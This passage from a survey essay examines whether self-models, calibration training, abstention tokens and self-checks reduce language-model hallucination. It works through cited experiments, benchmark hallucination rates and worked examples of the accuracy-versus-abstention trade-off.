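Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, used a monitor to decide when to abstain. They gave a frozen model short texts, only some of which contained the answer to a question. They subtracted the average activations for texts without the answer from the average for texts with it, and their system abstained whenever the activations scored low along the resulting direction. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the share of cases handled correctly, by answering or by abstaining, rose from 38% to about 75%.

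A second component edited the activations to produce better answers, but its edits degraded the signal for abstaining. Any built-in monitor could face this problem. A small correcting network removed 63% of the interference. However, the signal is about the supplied text, and a model can register that a passage doesn't mention a date without representing whether the model itself knows the date.

### A token for "I don't know"

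An older experiment gave the model a new word instead of a new network. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added one token to the vocabulary to stand for ignorance, then continued pretraining on ordinary text with a changed target. Whenever the model's favourite token was wrong, a share λ of the target moved from the token that came next to the new one:

λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(favourite token))

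Suppose the text continues with "Vienna", but the model gives "Salzburg" 50% and "Vienna" 10%. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.2), or 0.4, and training pushes the model towards 60% "Vienna" and 40% "I don't know". If "Vienna" had been the model's top prediction, λ would have been zero, and an additional penalty would have discouraged the "I don't know" token. The method avoids the bootstrapping paradox because the training signal comes from the model's own mistakes, so nobody has to label questions as known or unknown.

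The next table shows results for Mistral 7B on two sets of factual questions. The figures are shares of all questions, calculated from the published precision and recall, and the model declined to answer the remaining questions. The confidence threshold and repeated sampling methods use the original model without further training.

| Method | Trivia: right | Trivia: wrong | PopQA: right | PopQA: wrong |
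| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 52.0% | 48.0% | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Confidence threshold | 41.1% | 17.3% | 20.6% | 11.3% |
| Repeated sampling | 52.5% | 24.1% | 20.4% | 9.3% |
| New token | 52.0% | 19.7% | 20.5% | 5.7% |

On trivia, the new token removed well over half the errors without removing any right answers. On PopQA, it removed nine in ten errors but also about two in five right answers. Repeatedly sampling the original model achieved most of this improvement without the token. The training mainly gave the model a direct way to express doubt that its varying answers already revealed, and brought a modest further gain.

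The tuned model still made confident errors. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of its remaining failures by hand and found that 68.5% were the same wrong answers the original model had given. Training broke down in the two smallest models they tried, with 70 and 160 million weights, and larger models lost fewer right answers.

The method also treats every mispredicted token as a sign of ignorance, although most sentences can continue in several acceptable ways. The new token would come up often in a long response, so Cohen and colleagues ignored it when they tested the model on writing summaries. The method therefore suits short factual answers, but not yet a chatbot that writes several paragraphs.

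### Networks that predict themselves

Neither Gnosis nor the new token gives a network a description of its own workings. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, came closer to that. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews and, at the same time, to predict the activations in some of their own layers:

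loss = w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each task. The second term's only purpose is to make the network model itself, so the self-reference is deliberate.

Training can shrink the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. It evidently did some of the latter, since the self-predicting networks were simpler on both measures that Premakumar and colleagues used. The networks' accuracy hardly changed, apart from a small improvement on film reviews. When self-prediction had too much weight, the smallest networks trained on digits failed to learn their main task.

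These networks classify inputs and write no text, so they can't show whether self-prediction reduces hallucination. The self-prediction objective also gives little reason to expect that it would, because it doesn't measure whether the network's answers are correct. A network could predict its own activations perfectly and still mistake a 4 for a 9.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) had small networks alter their own components, record what happened, and learn to predict the effects of alterations they hadn't tried. Increasing the number of paired alterations from 4 to 56 cut the prediction error by more than half. Networks that used these predictions to choose how to reconfigure themselves made better choices than networks that chose at random.

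However, they did not do significantly better than networks that only remembered the results of earlier alterations. In an image classifier, the self-model had no advantage over trying repairs directly with the same budget. So a self-model can be accurate and useful but still no better than a simpler method.

### A reward for honest confidence

Training can also improve self-knowledge without adding a part. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, with every answer. They replaced the ordinary reward of 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one with this:

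reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence, but only 0.01 at 10%.

Let p be the actual chance that the answer is right. Averaging over the two outcomes gives:

expected reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

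The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating it earns 0.36 points on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. A model that states its true chance earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some other scoring rules lack this second property. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared term, an honest answer scores p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores zero, so below that threshold the model would do better to give one than to offer an honest guess. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared score avoids this problem, as do other scores with a limited range if they are scaled properly.

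They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. To calculate the calibration error in the table, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The separate rater is a second copy of the base model, trained to judge the first one's answers.

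| Version | Trained task: right | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward and separate rater | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward for honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

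On the trained task, the new reward almost eliminated miscalibration and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other sets, it cut the calibration error to less than half of that under the ordinary reward, but the remaining gap of 21 points is still large. The model's discrimination carried over almost completely to those sets, while the separate rater's did not, which is some evidence for getting the estimate from the model that answers. After training on mathematics, though, the rater discriminated better than the answering model on mathematics itself, by 0.78 to 0.67.

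The confidence stated by the model with the ordinary reward was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities of its answer tokens separated them with an AUROC of 0.72 on the trained task. The new reward seems to have taught the model to state something like the information already in those probabilities. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less than the new reward did, lowering the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

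The new reward changes the model's confidence in its answers far more than the answers themselves. The model still got 38% of the questions in its trained task wrong. The change in confidence can be a large improvement if "hallucination" means only confident errors, as Yona and colleagues define it, but it is almost no improvement if the term covers every false answer. With an AUROC of 0.69, the model still gives a wrong answer more confidence than a right one in roughly three comparisons out of ten. On the other sets, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

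*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes a training method that needs no answer key. It measures the probability a model assigns to its own answers, then fine-tunes the model to reply "I'm not sure" where that probability is low and to keep its answer where it is high. This performed about as well as the same method with correctness labels, which again suggests that the useful information was already in the model and the training connected it to behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses the accuracy of a model's self-judgments to set how strongly training reinforces each response, and reports that models became better at assessing their own performance on the target task.

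### What a model learns about its own accuracy

A model whose confidence estimates improve with training could be using information about its own state, or it could have memorized which topics it does badly on. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* found both. The experiment added a small set of weights and a probe to each of ten open models, and trained these additions to predict, before the model answered a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would put on the right option. The test questions covered topics left out of the training.

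The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of the rise may reflect a change of method, since the models stated their confidence in words before training and a probe read it from their activations afterwards. As noted earlier, the trained confidence followed accuracy near the training topics and consistency elsewhere. The study defines consistency like this:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities / log of the number of options)

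Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the options. Consistency is therefore 1 if one option gets all the probability and 0 if every option gets an equal share. Suppose a model puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 1% and its consistency is 0.88, so a monitor that follows consistency will rate the answer as nearly certain.

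On medical topics left out of its training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99. The correlation with medical accuracy is still high because a competent model that gives the same answer every time is usually right. The confidence is misleading only when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. On the medical questions, the model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it did worse than that on many of them.

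The study compares consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, since it draws on the state of the model's own beliefs, and accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, since an observer could learn the same thing from the model's exam results. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and also worked with a probe in the middle of the network. Accuracy tracking appeared later and largely vanished with the probe in that position. The more accurate signal therefore looks less like introspection, and it also did not transfer.

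These models were small and answered without reasoning. The added weights left them unable to answer questions, so each trained monitor is a modified copy of the model, used alongside the original.

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, found a similar limit in models that process images as well as text. They trained the models to predict their own accuracy on whole kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, then tested them on new kinds. The models learned how accurate they were overall. But given two new kinds of task, they picked the one they were worse at in only 48% to 68% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing by the average accuracy of other models was right in 94% to 96% of cases. For this purpose, training a model on another model's record worked just as well as training it on its own.

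Kim and Moon averaged the probability that each untrained model gave its own answers on five questions of each kind, without checking whether the answers were right. This average partly reflected where the model was weaker than other models, with a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the models' advance predictions. Both correlations are low, but they suggest that attempting a task reveals more about a model's weaknesses than any description of itself it had beforehand.

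### Training models to predict their own behaviour

A model can predict more about itself than its accuracy. Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark with nine types of question, including whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer, how often some feature would appear in its responses, and how likely it was to answer correctly. They score a model by how far it beats a simple rule based on its average behaviour. A model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases could be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change, but it would score zero.

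Current models have some success at predicting their own behavior, but they are far from perfect. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its solution to a programming problem would use a built-in function from a given list, but only one of its five attempts did.

To improve this skill, Zeng and colleagues took prompts from about 100 datasets and had another model propose edits to them. They ran the target model on both versions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correctly predicting whether its answer would change. On four datasets excluded from training, average skill rose in all three models they trained this way (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B).

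Transfer between kinds of question was less consistent. Training on one kind often helped with others, but by very different amounts. Training the models to imitate correct predictions, without reinforcement learning, didn't produce reliable transfer. When the training used long conversations instead of single questions, two of the models improved on the benchmark but Qwen3-8B got worse.

Zeng and colleagues then had the trained models predict one another. If the gains came from privileged access, each model should have been the best predictor of its own behaviour. But Qwen, the stronger model, could predict how Llama would react to edits better than Llama could, so general ability seems to account for much of the improvement. Self-prediction did have an advantage between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one kind of question. Overall, these results are weaker evidence for introspection than the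 earlier experiments by Binder and colleagues, in which every model was the best predictor of itself.

The benchmark's questions are about mathematics, programming, safety and social bias, so it doesn't show whether a model that predicts itself better also invents fewer facts. Anthropic's reflection training was about ethical conduct, so it doesn't show this either.

### Asking a model to check its answer

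The simplest addition is to have the model check its own answer. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then check their choices with a true-or-false question like the one Kadavath and colleagues used. Phalod mainly compared this check with the average probability of the tokens in the chosen option, which is available from the first pass.

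On hard school science questions, the check raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC from 0.555, barely above chance, to 0.886. On questions about common misconceptions, the same model rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and some other models got worse. A distilled DeepSeek model fell from 0.614 to 0.494. TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363, meaning it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored slightly better or clearly worse than its first-pass measure, depending on how the prompt phrased the check.

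This fits the earlier argument that self-review is better at catching slips than misconceptions stored in the weights, though Phalod cautions that the two sets of questions don't separate these errors cleanly. The extra pass also has to beat methods that don't need one. On the misconception questions, using the total probability of the chosen option instead of the average per token often worked better than the check.

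Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, got much higher scores by asking two models to state their confidence along with their answers. On 100 trivia questions, the stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three more sampled answers. Earlier studies, by contrast, had generally found repeated sampling to be the better method. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures depend on a few questions.

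In four of the nine errors and two of the eight, all the additional samples agreed with the wrong answer. Rewording the request for confidence, with the answers held fixed, moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold. A system that used such a threshold to decide what to show users would treat some answers differently because of the phrasing alone.

### Inserting doubt while a model reasons

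A model that checks its solution only at the end can't catch an early mistake until it has finished the remaining steps. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models with 7 to 15 billion weights solve mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the models wrote how confident they were in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each failed solution, and its answer matched a human check in 28 of 30 cases.

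The models' stated confidence was almost useless for finding these errors. It averaged between 95% and 99.9% at the first wrong step. It fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of the errors in Llama 3.1 8B and fewer than 2% in the other three models. Among steps at the same position in a solution, its AUROC was between 0.50, which is chance level, and 0.56.

Theron then overwrote the models' confidence and let them continue. Writing 10% instead of 95% after a wrong step raised the share of errors the models later corrected by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. With an added instruction to rethink, the best result was 38.5%. The models could therefore correct some errors when given low confidence, but they failed to produce that low confidence themselves. Moon had found the opposite failure, in which models contained a usable estimate but didn't act on it.

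When Theron wrote 10% after a correct step, the models sometimes abandoned sound reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 points. If a warning raised that share by 20 points after a wrong step and lowered it by 20 after a correct one, warnings would help overall only if more than half the flagged steps were wrong. Most steps in most solutions are correct, so a monitor that performed near chance level would do more harm than good.

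Theron measured only what the models wrote, and their activations may have contained more information. Gnosis, using different models, could predict failure on mathematics problems from the activations before half the response was written. Neither study tried feeding such a prediction back into the text as a statement of doubt, which would combine a working monitor with a working control.

### Describing a model to itself

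On the Effective Altruism Forum, IvY (2026) proposed a remedy that needs no training. IvY argues that language models have no internal way to distinguish a retrieved fact from an invented one, and that an accurate description of this and other blind spots could substitute for the missing ability. One copy of a model received a "mirror" prompt containing the description and an instruction to mark answers that fell in a blind spot, while a second copy received a generic prompt.

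IvY asked each copy five questions. The first copy marked four of its answers, including one on whether it experiences anything. It left the fifth unmarked, correctly replying that it was not the same AI that had answered a question the day before. IvY concedes that a prompt full of talk about uncertainty might make any model hedge more, but thinks the unmarked answer is evidence against that explanation. IvY has not run the obvious control, a prompt with just as much talk of uncertainty but no description of the blind spots.

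One run of five questions is weak evidence. All five were about the model itself, and IvY didn't predict that the prompt would make answers about the world more accurate. The premise that these models lack a self-model is also too strong, since probes, token probabilities and repeated sampling all separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

### The experiment still missing

All the language models in these experiments had finished pretraining before anyone added self-modelling. The largest one trained to predict itself was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, less than a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. None of the studies built a self-model into a large transformer from the start of pretraining and then counted its false statements. A company could have tried this without publishing the results.

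Cohen and colleagues suggest that their token could interact with how a model learns new facts if it were present from the start of pretraining. They worked with existing models because pretraining a competitive one would have cost too much, and because their method uses the rough calibration that these models already have.

Adding a self-model is also difficult in practice because what a model knows keeps changing while it learns. Zeng and colleagues could measure a model's behaviour once and keep training on those measurements because their training changed the model so little. Over a full pretraining run, the measurements would repeatedly go out of date. Damani and colleagues suspect that a changing target may help by forcing a model to keep adjusting its confidence to its current ability.

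A convincing test would need at least three models with the same architecture, data and computing budget. One would train normally, one would also learn to predict its own errors, and one would learn to predict a different model's errors. Adding a self-model would have worked if the second model made fewer false statements than the first on subjects left out of the error training, and not just by declining more questions. If the third did just as well, the benefit would have come from knowing which questions are hard, which would not have required a self-model.

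## Which errors a perfect self-model would remove

Nobody has published such a test, but we can calculate the largest effect it could find. Suppose we ask a model 1,000 factual questions of three kinds.

| Questions | Chance that the model's answer is right | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 95% | 570 | 30 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |

If the model answers every question, it gets 680 right and 320 wrong. A perfect self-model would give it the true probability of being right on each question. If it then answered only when that probability was above 75%, it would answer the 600 questions in the first row and decline the other 400, getting 570 right and 30 wrong.

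Declining the questions in the middle and last rows cuts errors by 91%, a large improvement for anyone who can't check the answers, but it also loses 110 right answers. Declining the last row avoids 190 errors and loses only 10 right answers, while declining the middle row avoids 100 errors and loses 100 right answers. Declining questions also adds nothing to the model's knowledge, and the model still gives 30 wrong answers with 95% confidence.

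This self-model separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91, which is above the usual published range. The score is below a perfect 1.0 because the self-model assigns the same confidence to the 30 wrong answers as to the 570 right ones. Telling those answers apart would take knowledge of the world rather than of the model itself.

Declining all 400 doubtful questions loses 110 right answers. The model could instead answer the first group plainly, hedge on the second and decline only the third, which would lose 10. Or it could look up the answers to all 400. If a search gives the right answer 90% of the time, the model ends up with 930 right. Searching for all 1,000 would give only 900, because the model's own answers to the first group are more accurate than search. Most of the gain comes from search, while the self-model adds 30 right answers and avoids 600 searches.

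### Ignorance, false beliefs and slips

The last row of the table covers ignorance that a model could detect, such as not knowing the birthdays that appear only once in the training data, the kind of fact behind Kalai and Vempala's bound. A self-model works best here because the model's own state indicates that it doesn't know the answer.

A perfect self-model would not remove false beliefs that the model holds firmly, which Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes", because the model would accurately report that it is sure.

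The 91% figure is therefore optimistic, because it assumes that the self-model represents how often the model's answers are right, which is partly a fact about the world. A self-model that tracked only how consistently the model gives each answer would do worse, and trained confidence does tend to follow consistency on unfamiliar subjects. If 40 of the 190 errors in the last row were misconceptions that the model repeats every time, this weaker self-model would miss them, leaving 70 errors instead of 30 and lowering the reduction to 78%.

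Slips in long reasoning are a third kind of error, which Yona and colleagues set aside. A slip is a mistake the model would usually not repeat, such as a dropped minus sign. If every step of a solution has a 99% chance of being right, a model with a 75% threshold should decline any problem that takes more than 28 steps. It would make fewer errors but be of little use for long tasks.

A self-model helps more if the risk is concentrated in a few steps. Suppose that in a 100-step solution, 90 steps are 99.9% reliable and the other ten are only 91% reliable. The whole solution has a 36% chance of being right. A model that could identify the ten risky steps could redo them, and getting them all right would raise the chance to 91%. If the risk were spread evenly, at 1% a step, perfecting any ten steps would raise the chance only from 37% to 40%. So the value of a self-model for reasoning depends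 on how predictable the errors are. In the small models that Theron tested, stated confidence hardly predicted them.

### How often current models answer wrongly instead of declining

Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, publishes the most useful current figures. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of factual questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original version, it made the same complaint about grading as Kalai and colleagues. At the time, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

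The test reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis describes this as guessing when a model should have declined, but the rate counts a firmly held false belief the same way as a guess. A model with a perfect self-model would never guess, but its 30 remaining errors would still give it a rate of 30/430, or 7.0%.

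The figures below come from two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for the Claude and Gemini models and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude's accuracy is calculated from its rate and its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy must be higher than Opus's. The last column is calculated from the other two.

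| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | more than 65% | 59% | at most 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The models with the lowest rates also gave the fewest right answers. Per 100 questions, Opus gave about seven more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon scores higher, 54 points to 48, if a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, but Opus scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty.

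Carbon must be declining mainly questions it would get wrong. When it gave a full answer, it was right about 93% of the time. If it were declining at random, it would also get about 93% right by answering every question, but the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had recorded by the start of November was 68%.

How well it does this depends on how many questions it would get right if it had to answer them all. If it would get 60% to 70% right, declining removed 85% to 88% of its errors, along with 3% to 17% of its right answers. This is close to the perfect self-model in the example, and better than the trade-off Yona and colleagues calculated from published discrimination scores. Those scores mostly came from older models, so the signal may no longer be as weak as they found.

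However, Carbon may give many partly right answers, which lower the rate without any abstention. The questions may also be unusually easy to sort into known and unknown, if a model tends to know such facts either well or not at all. And Carbon could be judging which questions are hard for any model, which doesn't require privileged access. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that such models have nothing inside them that tracks what they know.

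### What the spread says about the architecture

A cause that all four models share can't explain why one has a rate of 4% and another 59%. If they are all ordinary transformers, most of that difference must come from something else, such as their training or size.

It isn't certain that they are, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish few details of their designs. A defender of built-in self-reference could suggest that Gemini's rate is so low because Google has added a small monitor like Gnosis. Artificial Analysis has published nothing that rules this out.

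Gemini's history makes a change in training seem more likely. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, answered 56% of an earlier version of the test correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to Artificial Analysis. By the end of September 2026, Argon answered 50% correctly with a hallucination rate of 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later, Carbon was 10 points more accurate than Argon but had a higher hallucination rate. Google released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Companies can adjust how readily a model answers much faster than they can develop new architectures, but this evidence is only circumstantial.

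Experiments on open models are more conclusive. Wei and colleagues trained one version of a Llama model with no credit for admitting ignorance, and another with a reward that favoured admitting ignorance over making an error. By Artificial Analysis's formula, the first had a hallucination rate of 100% and the second 30%. The two versions have the same architecture, and the 70-point difference between them is larger than the 55-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon.

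This counts against blaming the architecture for how often models guess, but the architecture may still affect how well they choose which questions to decline. Wei's second version lost some right answers along with the errors, and a better monitor might have kept them.

### Why a low rate proves little

A model can get a low rate without a self-model. Suppose the model in the example declines 80% of the 1,000 questions at random. It answers the other 200, getting 136 right and 64 wrong, so its rate is 64/(64 + 800), or 7.4%. That is close to the 7.0% with a perfect self-model, but the model gives less than a quarter as many right answers.

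The perfect self-model's rate also depends heavily on where it sets its threshold, as the table shows.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers everything | 680 | 320 | 100% | 36 |
| Perfect self-model, answers at 50% or above | 670 | 130 | 39% | 54 |
| Perfect self-model, answers above 75% | 570 | 30 | 7.0% | 54 |
| Declines 80% at random | 136 | 64 | 7.4% | 7 |

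With the lower threshold, the same self-knowledge produces a rate of 39%. A high rate, such as Opus's 50%, could therefore reflect a low threshold for answering rather than poor self-knowledge. The net score can be used to identify the model that declines at random, but not to distinguish the two thresholds, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right leaves the score unchanged on average. Measuring self-knowledge separately would require each model's confidence in every answer, including those it would normally withhold.

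In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%. This probably means little. The model's name suggests it has about one billion weights, too few to store many obscure facts, so it most likely declined to answer almost every question.

Hallucination rates from different tests can't be compared. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, within hours, 2% (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model that month. A gap that large must come from what each test counts and which questions it uses. Even within one test, the choice of questions may matter. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% between the two versions, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from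 51% to 50%.

### A claimed proof that hallucination is unavoidable

A perfect self-model leaves 30 errors in the example, but could a better design remove those too? Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that no design can meet every demand people make of an answer. The theorem lists four:

1. The response is truthful.
2. It adds no information beyond what the model's knowledge supports.
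3. It reveals all the relevant knowledge the model has.
4. It is the best response that this knowledge allows.

Karpowicz argues that no language model can satisfy all four on questions that require it to combine knowledge held in different parts of the network. The proof models those parts as bidders competing to influence the response, then applies a theorem from economics about the limits of auctions and similar schemes. This version of the proof assumes that the knowledge in each part is discrete and independent of the knowledge in the others. Karpowicz calls this an idealized case, and it is unrealistic for parts that all learned from the same text.

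A second version drops the assumption of independence. The parts now give probabilities, which are scored by a rule that rewards honest reporting, such as the Brier score. The argument depends on a gap between the score of the parts' combined belief and the average of their individual scores. Suppose one part gives the right answer a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Under the logarithmic score, their scores average (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2, or −1.20. Their average belief, 50%, scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. This is 0.51 better, and Karpowicz interprets such a gap as confidence that no part can account for. A third version derives a similar gap from the formula that transformers use for attention.

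The mathematics of the gap is sound, but the interpretation is doubtful. In this example, the combined belief of 50% is less certain than either belief that went into it. Averaging forecasts often improves them for the same reason. At least for simple averaging, such a gap doesn't show that the result is overconfident, let alone that the model will state something false.

The theorem also allows a model to be truthful all the time, provided it gives up one of the other three demands. In Karpowicz's example, a user asks how negotiations between two countries ended. The model knows that they were discussing a trade agreement, but not the outcome. Inventing an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15% would be untruthful. "I don't have information about the outcome" is truthful, but it leaves out what the model knows about the talks. Claiming to be unsure of everything would also be untruthful, because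 the model does know something.

The remaining option is for the model to say that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't know how the negotiations ended. Karpowicz accepts that this answer is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that it may seem unsatisfying beside a confident invention. Most users would probably consider it the right answer. So abstaining does get around the theorem but leaves something out, while a partial answer may get around it and leave out very little. However, the model can give that partial answer only if it can identify which part of the story it is missing.

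Karpowicz grants that there is merit in the objection that a low enough error rate would be good enough in practice. To those who would rely on outside sources, Karpowicz replies that the sources can be incomplete or contradict one another, so the model still has to select which information to rely on. Karpowicz also suggests adding a layer that balances truthfulness against creativity, depending on the task. Since the theorem is supposed to hold for every architecture, such a layer could manage the trade-off but not eliminate it.

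Other impossibility results that Yona and colleagues cite also allow a model to avoid false answers by abstaining. One, by Xu and colleagues, uses a diagonal argument. Given a list of models, they define the right answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second, and so on. No model on the list can then answer every question correctly, but a model that replies "I don't know" to its question has not given a false answer.

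Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a model can't reduce its hallucinations below a certain level without drastically narrowing the range of its output. The 1,000 questions illustrate a simple version of this trade-off. The model is equally confident in all 600 answers it gives, so its self-model could remove the last 30 errors only by having it decline those 600 questions too, and it would then answer nothing.
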